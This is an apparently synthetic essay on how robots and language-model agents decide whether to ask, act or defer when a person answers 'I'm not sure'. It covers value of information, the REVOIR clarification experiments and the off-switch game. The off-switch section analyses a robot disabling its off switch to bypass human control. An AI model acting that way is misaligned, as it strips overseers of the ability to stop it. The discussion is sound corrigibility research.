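# When the human is unsure: how an autonomous system should ask instead of act

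## What a person means by "I'm not sure"

People often cannot answer the questions that autonomous systems, from household robots to language-model assistants, ask them. They may say "I'm not sure", put "probably" in front of a yes, skip the question or hesitate. Each of these is a signal of uncertainty, a word or act that shows the person lacks knowledge or confidence about what the system has asked or is about to do. Roboticists, decision theorists, survey researchers and builders of language-model assistants have studied these signals, mostly separately. In every case, the system has to go ahead, ask again, look for the answer elsewhere or leave things as they are, and the sensible choice depends a good deal on why the person is unsure.

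### A box in the garage

A household robot is clearing a garage. It has already put broken tools and flattened cartons in the skip when it comes to a closed box with no label. It asks the owner whether the box is rubbish. She glances over and says, "I think so, but I'm not sure."

The robot's question is a query, a step a system takes to get information from a person before it commits to an action. The owner leans towards throwing the box out, so her reply isn't a no, but it is weaker than the yes she would have given for the cartons. It is still more useful than silence, because the robot now knows which way she leans and that she could easily be wrong.

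Software that sorts replies into a few categories loses part of this. Louis, Roth and Radlinski (2020), in *I'd rather just go to bed*, collected 34,268 yes/no questions with answers that avoid the words "yes" and "no", and asked five annotators to interpret each answer. By majority vote, 2,404 answers (7 percent) meant "probably yes" or "probably no". The researchers also offer a coarser set of labels that merges these into plain yes and no, because annotators often confused the hedged labels with the firm ones and agreed much more without the distinction. *Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages* (2023) uses only three labels. "Probably yes" counts as yes, and "I don't know" is grouped with changes of subject as uninformative.

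Survey data suggest that "uninformative" is too harsh a word for "don't know" answers, because they have some predictive value. *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”* (2021) covers 161 survey questions and finds that the share of people answering "don't know" explains about half the variation in confidence among the people who did answer. This result describes groups, so a robot cannot use it to tell what one owner is thinking.

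Insisting on a yes or no is no better. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* quotes a respondent who answered "don't know" to a question about the US estate tax, then saw the same question a few pages later without that option. The respondent had learned nothing in between and had "no idea at all". A robot that presses its owner for a straight answer will probably get one, but the answer will seem more certain than the owner is.

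### Six reasons for the same words

To answer a question, a respondent has to understand it, retrieve the relevant information and form a judgement. *Are You a Boy or a Girl?* explains that respondents can fail at any of these steps or decide that answering isn't worth the effort. There are therefore at least six possible explanations for what the owner said in the garage.

She may be unsure because she lacks a fact. She knows that old magazines can go and family letters must stay, but she packed the box years ago and has forgotten what is in it. Asking her again won't help, so the robot should look in the box.

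Or she knows that it holds forty jam jars, and keeping them and recycling them seem about equally good to her. She is indifferent, so the robot can pick either. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a limit of discernibility, where two options differ so little that a person struggles to tell them apart and may choose at random.

Suppose instead that the box holds her late father's suits. She needs the space, but they were his. She can't rank either option above the other, yet she doesn't consider them equal, a condition called incomparability. Benavoli and colleagues represent it as a person having several utility functions, with one option better on one function and worse on another. Incomparability differs from indifference in that a small payment doesn't resolve it. She would give up the jars at once if the recycling centre paid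 a euro for them, but a euro wouldn't help her decide about the suits. The robot should set the box aside and leave the decision to her.

She may also have no settled preference, because the box holds camping gear and she has never camped. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that this is common, and that assistants wrongly treat everyone as an expert who only needs to be asked. In the study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and were asked about ten features, such as neckline and material. They could answer, ask for examples or ask for a technical explanation. All of them wanted help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85 percent of cases after seeing examples, and in 75 percent after an explanation. The study counted any non-empty answer as a preference, so it is unclear how many of these preferences would have lasted. Still,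 it is fairly clear that the system should help her find out what she prefers, by showing her the tent or explaining what the stove is for.

Sometimes people say "I'm not sure" because the question is unclear. "Rubbish", for example, could mean landfill or anything that leaves the house. Hunter, Fine and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive testing in 19 countries to refine WHO's Sexual Health Assessment*, conducted 645 interviews to find out how people understood a draft questionnaire. On one item, many participants chose "unsure" because they did not understand the question, although the option was meant for people who understood it but did not know the answer. Another item asked how safe people felt in everyday life, and some chose "it varies or unsure" because home and the street felt so different, so the team split the item in two. When a robot's question causes this kind of uncertainty,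 the robot should rephrase it, and perhaps ask two smaller questions.

Finally, the owner may be on the phone and say "I'm not sure" to get the question over with. *Political and affective polarisation in a democracy in crisis* notes that an explicit "don't know" option also attracts people who want to finish a survey with little effort. In that case, the robot should ask later.

The words "I'm not sure" rarely identify the cause of a person's uncertainty, and the asker can be part of it. Callens and Loosveldt (2018), in *'Don't Know' Responses to Survey Items on Trust in Police*, analysed 52,458 interviews from 27 European countries. Respondents answered "don't know" to about 0.5 percent of the questions with interviewers at the low end and 17.7 percent with those at the high end. Differences in the respondents' age, education, gender and political interest did not account for the gap. A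 robot that often gets the answer "I'm not sure" should first check whether its own questions are the cause.

Hedges roughly track what a speaker knows. In a 1993 experiment by Smith and Clark, adults answering factual questions hedged and hesitated more when they were less confident. West, Baer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Young Children Use Verbal Disfluency as a Cue*, found the same pattern in sixty children aged five to eight, who also hedged more when they were wrong. But the link to confidence disappeared when the children doubted a right answer or were confident in a wrong one. A robot should therefore treat "I think" as decent evidence of what a speaker knows, but not much more than that.

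### The owner's uncertainty and the robot's

The owner and the robot can each be unsure when the other is not. If she packed the box yesterday, she knows it holds Christmas lights, but the robot can see only cardboard and can find out by asking her once. Now suppose she doesn't know what is in the box, but the robot has seen mouldy newspapers through a torn flap, and she told it last week to throw out all newspapers. The robot needs no further answer from her, but it can help by telling her what it saw.

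Knowing what someone wants does not remove the problem either. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot that knows a person's preferences perfectly may still lack a key fact the person has, and so choose something the person knows to be disastrous. For example, a robot can know exactly how much its owner treasures her letters and still throw them away because it doesn't know they are in an unmarked box.

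*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this split into a procedure for software agents. The system generates several plausible readings of the person's goal and predicts its next action under each. If the readings lead to different actions, the person has to settle it, so the system asks a clarifying question about what the request means. If the action is uncertain even within a single reading, the system lacks a fact about the world and checks it. For example, "Clear out the garage" might mean throwing away what is broken or throwing away what nobody uses. These readings lead to different actions for a pair of skis that work but nobody uses, so the robot should ask. Under either reading, the robot can't decide what to do with the closed box until someone opens it.

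In the simulated retail and airline service tasks that Li and colleagues examined, 89.1 percent of 19,022 steps concerned facts about the world and 10.9 percent concerned the user. This proportion will not carry over to garages, which don't keep databases as airlines do. Their method completed 28.17 percent of tasks on average, 4.57 percentage points more than the best earlier method. Asking the right source helps, but most tasks still failed with the small models they used.

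A robot's uncertainty can also come from its equipment. *Vision* (2026), a proposal for home assistants, suggests that the system ask a general question about window blinds when it doesn't know the user's habits, ask about the present moment when it knows the habits but not the situation, and wait when a sensor is temporarily unreliable. The robot may also misread the person. *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists ways to detect human uncertainty, including facial movements, gestures and brain signals, and notes that the detection models have uncertainty of their own.

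### Reward, belief and the assistance game

To describe all this to a machine, researchers usually start with a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the person the system serves. It is easy to make mistakes when writing one by hand. In a standard example, a vacuum robot earns reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up, so its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

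So the system treats the reward function as something to learn. It holds a belief, a set of probabilities over what the person wants and what is true, and updates it by Bayes' rule when the person replies. It multiplies the probability of each possibility by how likely the reply would be if that possibility held, then rescales the results to add up to one. This requires a response model, the assumed probability of each possible reply given what the person wants and knows. To use invented numbers, suppose the robot in the garage starts at even odds that the owner would want the box gone if she knew its contents.

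| Reply | If she would want it gone | If she would want it kept |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 60% | 10% |
| "I think so, but I'm not sure" | 30% | 20% |
| "No" | 10% | 70% |

After her hedged reply, the possibility "gone" gets 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 and "kept" gets 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. Dividing 0.15 by the total, 0.25, gives the robot a 60 percent belief that the box should go. A firm yes would have raised it to 86 percent. A robot that treats the hedge as a yes is therefore far too confident, while one that ignores it stays at 50 percent. Whether 60 percent is enough to act on depends on how bad a mistake would be.

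Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the most general version of the usual response model. They treat whatever a person does as a roughly rational choice from a set of options $C$:

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

Here $r(c)$ is the reward of the robot behaviour that option $c$ stands for, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options differ by one unit of reward, a person with $\beta = 1$ chooses the better one 73 percent of the time, and a person with $\beta = 3$ chooses it 95 percent of the time. The model applies to many kinds of choice, including switching a robot off, which counts as choosing "stop" over "carry on".

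When the robot asks a person to compare two behaviours, the set $C$ contains only those two behaviours, so the model has no place for the reply "I'm not sure". Someone could add it as a third option, but would then have to say which robot behaviour it stands for, and that behaviour would be different in each of the cases of the jam jars, the suits and the forgotten letters.

A person who is unsure of the facts can still teach the system about her preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves that, for yes/no decisions, uncertainty can make preferences easier to learn. Nobody quarantines a traveller who is certainly healthy, so that decision reveals nothing about the official's preferences. But suppose an official quarantines travellers with a 10 percent chance of infection and lets those with a 5 percent chance go. If the official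 is choosing well, she must consider missing a sick traveller between nine and nineteen times as bad as detaining a healthy one.

The assistance game models the person and the machine together. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the original version, in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. Both know how likely each possible reward function was at the start, but only the human knows which one is real. The robot has to act on its belief about the reward function, and since both gain when that belief improves, the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn.

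In their example, a human values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1 - \theta$, and makes two items while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.51, she slightly prefers paperclips. If only her own two items counted, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips, and that started with every value of $\theta$ equally likely, will infer that she strongly prefers them and make 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each and the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

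She can do this because she knows her own $\theta$, whereas the owner of the box may not know theirs. In the original game both players also see the whole state of the world, so nobody has forgotten what is in a box, and a single reward function ranks every pair of outcomes, which rules out incomparability. Of the six explanations for "I'm not sure", only indifference obviously fits this game. Ten years later, it is still standard to assume a well-informed human. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) has an objective "known to the human", and Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, pair an informed human with an uninformed assistant. An exception is *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), in which the human is still learning what she likes. A simulated robot that ignored this could leave her worse off than no robot.

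## When asking is worth more than acting

After the owner says "I think so, but I'm not sure", the robot in the garage can throw the box away, leave it where it is or try to find out more. The right choice depends on what she stands to gain or lose. Suppose the robot first thought there was a 73 percent chance that the box was rubbish, because most things in this garage are, and her reply raised that to 80 percent. Throwing out rubbish gains her 10 points, because she gets the space back. Throwing out something valuable loses her 60. Keeping the box changes nothing and counts as 0.

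Throwing the box away is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 points on average. A robot that has to decide now should keep the box, even though it is probably rubbish. It would have to be more than about 86 percent sure that the box was rubbish for throwing it out to be the better choice.

Now suppose the robot could find out for certain whether the box is rubbish. Eight times in ten it would learn that it is, throw the box out and gain 10 points. Otherwise it would keep the box and get 0. That averages 8 points. The best it could do without the answer was 0, so the answer is worth 8 points. This is the value of information, the expected gain from deciding after an answer instead of before it.

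### A free answer never hurts on average

Ronald Howard explained how to calculate the value of information in a 1966 paper, which Howard and Matheson reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that if an answer is free and the agent may ignore it, getting the answer never lowers the agent's expected reward. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a proof in the 1920s, in a note published much later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points to another forerunner from 1931.

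The proof is short. Let $\theta$ stand for what might be true, $m$ for an answer the agent might hear, and $U(a,\theta)$ for the reward of action $a$ when $\theta$ is true. Then

$$\sum_m \max_a \sum_\theta P(m,\theta)\,U(a,\theta) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_m \sum_\theta P(m,\theta)\,U(a,\theta)$$

On the right, the agent must choose one action before hearing the answer, while on the left it hears the answer first and then chooses the best action for it. It could still choose the right-hand side's action every time, so the left-hand side can't be smaller.

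In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare learning before acting to a government that can either set one tax regime for the whole United States or give each state the regime that suits it best. No state does worse under the tailored scheme, so the country doesn't either. Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* that the gain is zero when every possible answer leads to the same action, or when the agent already knows which answer is coming.

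The result holds only on average, so even an answer that takes no time or effort to get can still cause harm in a particular case. For example, the owner may say "definitely rubbish" and be wrong. The proof also relies on several assumptions, most of which can fail for a household robot.

One assumption behind asking first is that getting an answer takes no time, patience or money. Another is that asking leaves the world unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this second assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott keeps asking whether it is dry, Costello finally says it is, because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. A robot that slits open a sealed collector's item to check its value makes the same mistake.

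The agent must also update its belief by Bayes' rule, choose the best action afterwards, and know in advance that it will do both. A robot that treats every "I think so" as a firm yes doesn't meet these conditions. If the owner's guesses are right only half the time and the robot treats them as certain, it throws out the box whenever she guesses "rubbish" and loses 2 points on average, whereas it would lose nothing by ignoring her. A robot that has to obey her answer loses the same amount, but because of deference rather than information.

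Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception, involving an unmarked clock whose hand can point in any of 60 directions. If the hand is at 53, a glance reveals only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the glance makes "even" look likely exactly when the number is odd, and vice versa. Someone who can bet on odd or even, at 60 cents for a chance of a dollar, does better not to look. Whether the glance provides that evidence is disputed, and the problem requires a rather special bet, so it probably isn't a concern for people who build robots.

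Imprecision is a more practical problem. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, at least under the plausible existing theories of how such agents should decide. In the case of the box with the late father's suits, a robot that represents the owner's torn feelings with several utility functions can no longer assume that a free answer is worth having.

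### How good the answer has to be

The owner isn't certain, so an answer from her is worth less than 8. Say that her answer is right with probability $q$, whatever the box holds. If the robot throws out the box when she says "rubbish" and keeps it otherwise, it gains 10 whenever the box is rubbish and she says so, and loses 60 whenever the box is valuable and she gets it wrong:

$$0.8 \times q \times 10 \;-\; 0.2 \times (1-q) \times 60 \;=\; 20q - 12$$

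When this is negative, the robot does better to ignore her and keep the box, so the answer is worth 0. If she were wrong more than 60 percent of the time, the robot could do better by doing the opposite of what she said, but few owners are wrong that often. The table deducts 1 point for her time and attention.

| What the robot could get | Right | Worth | After a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another guess from the owner | 60% | 0 | −1 |
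| An answer from someone who helped her pack | 75% | 3 | 2 |
| The owner's answer after she looks inside | 95% | 7 | 6 |
| A perfect answer | 100% | 8 | 7 |

If she is right 60 percent of the time, a second answer of "rubbish" would raise the robot's belief from 80 to 86 percent. That only just reaches the break-even point, so the robot would gain nothing by asking again. The 86 percent is also too high, because it counts her second guess as new evidence. She would be relying on the same faded memory, so she would mostly repeat her first answer.

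When someone says "I'm not sure," repeating the question can be pointless, but asking for something else can still be well worth it. A good answer would still be worth 7 or 8 points. The robot has learned only that she can't give one from memory, so it should ask her to open the box.

Howard and Matheson put dollar values on such a case. A regulator must permit, restrict or ban a suspected carcinogen without knowing how many people are exposed to it or how active it is. The best choice for now is to restrict it, at an expected cost of \$2.2 million. Perfect knowledge of the exposure would be worth \$0.4 million, because the regulator should ban the substance if exposure is high. But the available exposure test is worth nothing, because it is so inaccurate that the regulator should still restrict the substance whether the result is low, medium or high.

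### Stakes, costs and second chances

The 60-point loss assumes that nobody can get the box back. Suppose instead that the skip stays in the drive until Friday and the owner is sure to notice a mistake. A mistake then loses only 5 points, for the effort of climbing in and fetching the box. Throwing the box out is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 points. A perfect answer would raise this to 8, but asking the question loses at least the 1 point gained, so the robot may as well go ahead.

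This works only if somebody notices the mistake. An owner who has forgotten what is in the box won't miss it before Friday, and then the loss is 60 again. Because she is unsure, her answers are less useful before the robot acts, and the robot can't count on her corrections afterwards. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also lists irreversibility among five constraints that leave less room for error in physical work than in work on a computer.

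Many systems skip these calculations and follow a fixed rule, such as acting once they are 80 percent sure. But no single threshold suits both the box and a wobbly chair that the owner would hardly miss. In the garage, a robot following the 80 percent rule throws out the box and loses 4 points on average. Throwing out the chair by mistake loses only 1 point, compared with 60 for the box, so the robot does better on average by throwing out the chair whenever it is more than 9 percent sure that the chair is rubbish. If the robot is 50 percent sure, a perfect answer is worth half a point, less than the bother of asking, but under the rule the robot asks anyway.

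Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, make this case for language-model agents. They object that confidence thresholds need separate tuning for every task, and that other methods don't account for differences in the stakes of decisions. Their agent weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort it requires from the user. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, scoring up to 1.36 utility points higher when questions required a lot of effort.

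Another common approach is to ask the question that most reduces the system's uncertainty. Information gain measures that reduction, usually in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. At 80 percent confidence, the robot has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether the box is rubbish. Suppose it also has no idea whether the owner packed the box this year or last, which is one bit of uncertainty, and that the date reveals nothing about the contents. A robot that maximised information gain over everything it was unsure of would ask her when she packed the box, even though it would leave the box where it was whatever she answered.

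Information gain can still work well when the uncertainty is about something that determines what the agent should do. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to step in with questions when an agent ran into trouble while serving a customer. They rewarded the model when an answer raised the probability it gave to the customer's true goal. In one comparison on retail and airline tasks, an untrained version stepped in 4.2 times per task, and the success rate fell from 15.4 to 14.9 percent. The trained version stepped in 1.3 times, and the success rate rose to 17.8 percent. With five different agents, success rose by 3.7 percent on average, with 0.3 extra steps per task. The customer's goal largely determined what the agent had to do, so the model had few chances to earn reward for learning things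 that didn't matter to the task.

A system with a precise model of the decision can calculate the value of a question. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which a solver computes exactly how much each missing fact could change the best plan. Ordinary requests in plain language come without such a model, so a system has to estimate the value of a question some other way.

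### Estimating the value of a question in plain language

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that does this with a language model. REVOIR treats the conversation as an assistance game. Such a game can't be solved exactly when the goal could be anything a person can put into words, so it works with a few guesses at the goal.

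One of their test questions asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. There is a 1947 film, a 1994 remake and at least two television versions. REVOIR handles the question as follows:

1. A language model writes down up to five readings of the request. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far, and the system rescales the scores into weights that add up to one. These weights are its belief.
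2. The model drafts an answer and scores the draft under each reading. The weighted average is the value of answering now.
3. The model proposes five clarifying questions. For each question, it plays a user who holds the first reading and replies as that user would, then does the same for the other readings.
4. After each imagined reply, the system updates its weights, drafts a new answer and scores it. The average of these scores, minus the cost of the exchange, is the value of asking that question.
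5. If the best question is worth more than answering now, the system asks it. Otherwise it answers.

When the assistant's answer ends the conversation, the rule is to ask if

$$\sum_n w_n\,R(b_n) - C \;>\; R(b)$$

Here $w_n$ is the weight of reading $n$, $b_n$ is the belief after an imagined reply from a user with that reading, $R$ is the expected score of the answer the system would give, and $C$ is the penalty. In the main experiment, the penalty was zero for messages of up to 100 words from the assistant and 50 from the user, and increased with length beyond those limits.

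The rule changes if the user can correct a wrong answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system gives the 1947 film a weight of 0.6 and the remake 0.4, and that naming the right actor scores 1 and naming the wrong one scores 0. Answering "Edmund Gwenn" is worth 0.6. Asking which version she means is worth 1 − $C$, so without corrections the system should ask whenever $C$ is below 0.4. With corrections, it can answer immediately and try again in the 40% of cases where it is wrong. If a correction also lowers the score by $C$, answering first is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − $C$), or 1 − 0.4$C$. That is always better than 1 − $C$, because the user has to explain herself only when the system has misunderstood her.

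A wrong film wastes a few seconds of her time, and REVOIR's calculations for this task include no penalty close to the 60 points for a lost box. They also assume that she will notice the mistake. The system sets the chance of a correction at one minus its largest weight, so it relies on her more when it is less sure. That reliance is reasonable when the person knows which film she saw, but much less so when she has forgotten what she packed.

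Good's guarantee doesn't quite cover this system either. His proof assumes the agent has the same options before and after the answer, but a language model writes a new draft each time, and a poor draft can cancel the benefit of a good reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a weaker version. If the system writes $K$ drafts and each has a chance $\delta$ of being bad, the chance that all of them are bad is $\delta^K$, so with enough drafts the gain remains, provided the good ones are close enough to the best possible answer. In the question-answering experiment, the system wrote only one draft to save computing.

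### Answering ambiguous questions

That experiment used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions that each have several possible meanings. A language model played a user who had one of those meanings in mind, and the same model graded the final answer from 0 to 1. In one version the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, and in the other the user could reject the answer and explain what she had meant.

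Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with several alternatives. One was identical except that it replaced the task reward with certainty (formally, the logarithm of the weight on the true reading), so the value of a question became its information gain. Another kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a tuned threshold. A third was ReAct, a widely used method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and action and decides when to ask. The table gives the results for the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, with the standard word limits.

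| Method | Questions, no corrections | Score | Questions plus corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| Information-gain twin | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Uncertainty threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |

The scores are close together, but they had little room to differ. The same model scored 0.495 when it answered without asking anything and 0.619 when it was given the correct answer. REVOIR did about as well as ReAct but asked the user half as many questions.

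When the researchers raised the word limits, the twin asked nine questions per conversation but hardly improved. With corrections and a medium limit, it reached 0.577, slightly above REVOIR's best result, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections. If the user's time didn't matter, the two would be about equally good.

REVOIR was also the only method that made good use of corrections. At the standard limits, it asked half as many questions when the user could correct it, and at all the higher limits the total of questions and corrections also fell. The other methods asked more questions when corrections were available, although they should have asked fewer. A fixed rule for when to stop asking carries over poorly from one setting to another. On a scale from 0 (all readings equally likely) to 1 (certainty), the best tuned threshold for Llama-3.1-70B was 0.25 without corrections and 0.85 with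 them.

With two more capable models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR beat every version of ReAct. ReAct now had the opposite fault and asked very little. When the researchers ran it with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, it hardly asked at all above "low", and its scores improved only slightly and unevenly. They saw similar trends in other reasoning models, and infer that these models use the extra effort to improve their answer to the question as they understood it, rather than to check whether they understood it.

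With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering directly with some reasoning surprisingly outscored every method that asked questions. When asked about Santa, the model listed the actors from four versions. The grader didn't mark answers down for length, so covering every reading scored well. For a factual question, that is often a fair alternative to asking, if the user doesn't mind reading the list. A robot deciding whether to throw out or keep a box can't do the same, because it has to choose one.

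### Cooking for someone with hidden preferences

The other experiment is more like the garage case. In ADAPT, a text simulation of a kitchen with more than 230 objects, an assistant has to make breakfast for someone whose preferences it doesn't know, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished meal meets. REVOIR asked all its questions before cooking, while the methods it was compared with could ask questions as they cooked.

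| Method | Preferences met | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28–29% | 0 |
| STaR-GATE, fine-tuned to ask | 34% | 2 |
| Reflection-DPO, fine-tuned to ask | 43–44% | 10 |
| Always asks | 51–52% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 50–52% | 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users | 56–59% | 2 |
| Knows the preferences | 66% | 0 |

Given other users' preferences as examples, REVOIR met 56 to 59 percent of the current user's preferences. The better of the two fine-tuned systems met about 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions. STaR-GATE asked as few questions as REVOIR but gained much less from them, so asking few questions doesn't alone explain REVOIR's result.

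The value-of-information calculation also explains only part of the result, because a system can't estimate what an answer is worth if its beliefs about the person are poor. The version in the table tracks each possible preference separately, with its own probability. Another version compared complete sets of preferences instead, with the same method for deciding when to ask. Without examples, it met only 33 to 35 percent of preferences, no better than ReAct.

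It is also odd that REVOIR stopped after two questions. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, on a scale where meeting every preference is worth 1. A system given the preferences still did 7 to 10 points better, so some useful questions probably remained.

### Looking one question ahead

The way REVOIR looks ahead may be part of the reason. It assumes the robot will ask one question, get one reply and then act, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the owner and her brother would each be right about the box 60 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. Her answer alone is worth nothing, as the table for the garage shows, and the same is true of his. But if both say "rubbish", the robot's belief that the box is rubbish rises to 90 percent and it should throw the box out. Together the two answers are worth 0.96 points, but a robot that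 looks only one question ahead would not ask either of them.

The same is true of the regulator's tests. The exposure test alone is worth nothing and a test of the substance's activity alone is worth \$0.24 million, but together they are worth \$0.46 million. Looking further ahead would fix this, but it would take far more computing because every imagined reply leads to a new set of possible questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave this to future work, along with the ability to mix questions and actions freely. For now, REVOIR couldn't, for example, lift the flap of the box, see something unexpected and then go and find the owner.

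The users in these experiments were simulated. To check the simulation, people read 89 of the question-answering conversations and said whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 cases, but rejected only 8 of the 18 answers it had rejected. Real users may therefore be easier to please, and may offer fewer corrections than REVOIR received here.

The simulated users also knew exactly what they wanted. In one variant, the researchers made them inattentive by giving them a 20 percent chance at each turn of saying something like "I don't remember exactly" or "Not sure, whatever you think is right." REVOIR didn't account for such replies, yet it still scored highest with both Llama models when there were no corrections. When the researchers raised the chance to 90 percent, REVOIR and its information-gain version largely maintained their performance,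 while ReAct became visibly worse.

That is encouraging about noise, but those replies came at random from someone who knew the answer, so it made sense to ask again. An owner who has forgotten what is in a box still won't know a minute later. To stop asking her, a system needs a response model that includes "I'm not sure" as a possible reply and treats one such reply as making another more likely.

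## Whether to defer to a person who is unsure

A robot that asks a person a question can either consult her, which means hearing her answer and then choosing for itself, or defer to her, which means letting her decision stand. This choice can affect the outcome when she is unsure, but not when she is always right.

Suppose the robot has seen mouldy newspapers through a torn flap and is 95 percent sure that the box is rubbish. Throwing out rubbish still gains 10 points, throwing out something valuable loses 60, and keeping the box scores 0. The owner is right 75 percent of the time, whatever the box holds.

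| What the robot does | Average worth |
|---|---|
| Throws the box out without asking | 6.5 |
| Asks and obeys | 6.375 |
| Asks, then decides for itself | 6.5 |

Obeying her does slightly worse because she would keep a lot of rubbish. In 23.75 percent of cases she wrongly says "keep it", which loses 2.375 points on average. In 3.75 percent of cases she rescues something valuable, which gains 2.25. Consulting her makes no difference, because even after she says "keep it", the robot would be 86.4 percent sure that the box was rubbish. That is just above the 85.7 percent it needs to throw the box out, so it would do so anyway.

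If the robot were only 80 percent sure, obeying the same owner would be worth 3 points, while acting alone would be worth at most 0. So a robot that maximises expected reward has less reason to defer when the person is less reliable or when it is more confident itself. This is sensible if its confidence is justified, but an overconfident robot stops deferring when it most needs correcting.

### The off-switch game

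Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this problem in an extreme form, where the person decides whether to switch the robot off. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to her, but it doesn't know $U$. It moves first and has three options:

1. It acts at once and bypasses her, for example by disabling the off switch. She gets $U$.
2. It proposes the action and waits. She either lets it go ahead, for $U$, or switches it off, for 0.
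3. It switches itself off, for 0.

Suppose she is rational, which here means that she allows the action whenever $U$ is at least zero and stops it otherwise. If the robot waits, she gets the better of $U$ and 0 every time. The gain over the robot's own best choice is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0) \;\ge\; 0$$

This is the argument for free information, applied to her decision. The robot gains by waiting whenever it considers both positive and negative values of $U$ possible, however confident it is. With an owner who is never wrong, waiting is worth 9.5 points for the box, 3 more than throwing it out. A robot that was 99.9 percent sure would still gain 0.06 points.

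The argument depends on her choice tracking $U$. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would give a mixture of acting and doing nothing, which can't beat the better of the two. An owner who has completely forgotten what is in the box is no better than a coin toss on that question. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has information about the right action that the toddler lacks, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. If the robot is certain of $U$, waiting is optimal only if the human never errs.

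They also use the usual response model, in which a person errs mostly when little is at stake. The chance that she allows an action worth $U$ is $1/(1+e^{-U/t})$, where $t$ is $1/\beta$, so a larger $t$ means more mistakes. The robot weighs what it could learn from her choice against the risk that she wrongly overrules it. It has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain, and less when she makes more mistakes.

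This model fits someone who is careless about small things, but it fits a forgetful owner badly. Under this model with $t = 10$, a person would agree to throw out rubbish 73 percent of the time and would agree to a 60-point loss only 0.25 percent of the time. Deferring to that person would be worth 6.94 points, more than the 6.5 for throwing the box out. The forgetful owner is right about rubbish slightly more often, 75 percent of the time, but she also gives up a valuable box one time in four because she doesn't know that anything is at stake. A robot that used this model for her would defer only because it assumed she had knowledge she lacks.

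In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain than that reduced its usefulness, especially when it had more actions to choose from. They also point out that the human is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and only then decide. In the garage, the robot could harmlessly look in the box for more information, but disabling a switch first would not be safe.

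Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the special assumptions about the robot's belief and the person's errors. They turned the problem into a Bayesian game, in which chance first settles what the robot doesn't know, including whether the human will choose well. An erring human acts as if she wanted the opposite of what is good for her. This sounds odd, but it covers any mistake in a choice between two options. The robot then needs only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, her reliability when it is good and when it is bad, and the average gain and loss. One formula in their theorem contains a slip, which the proof corrects. Acting beats waiting when

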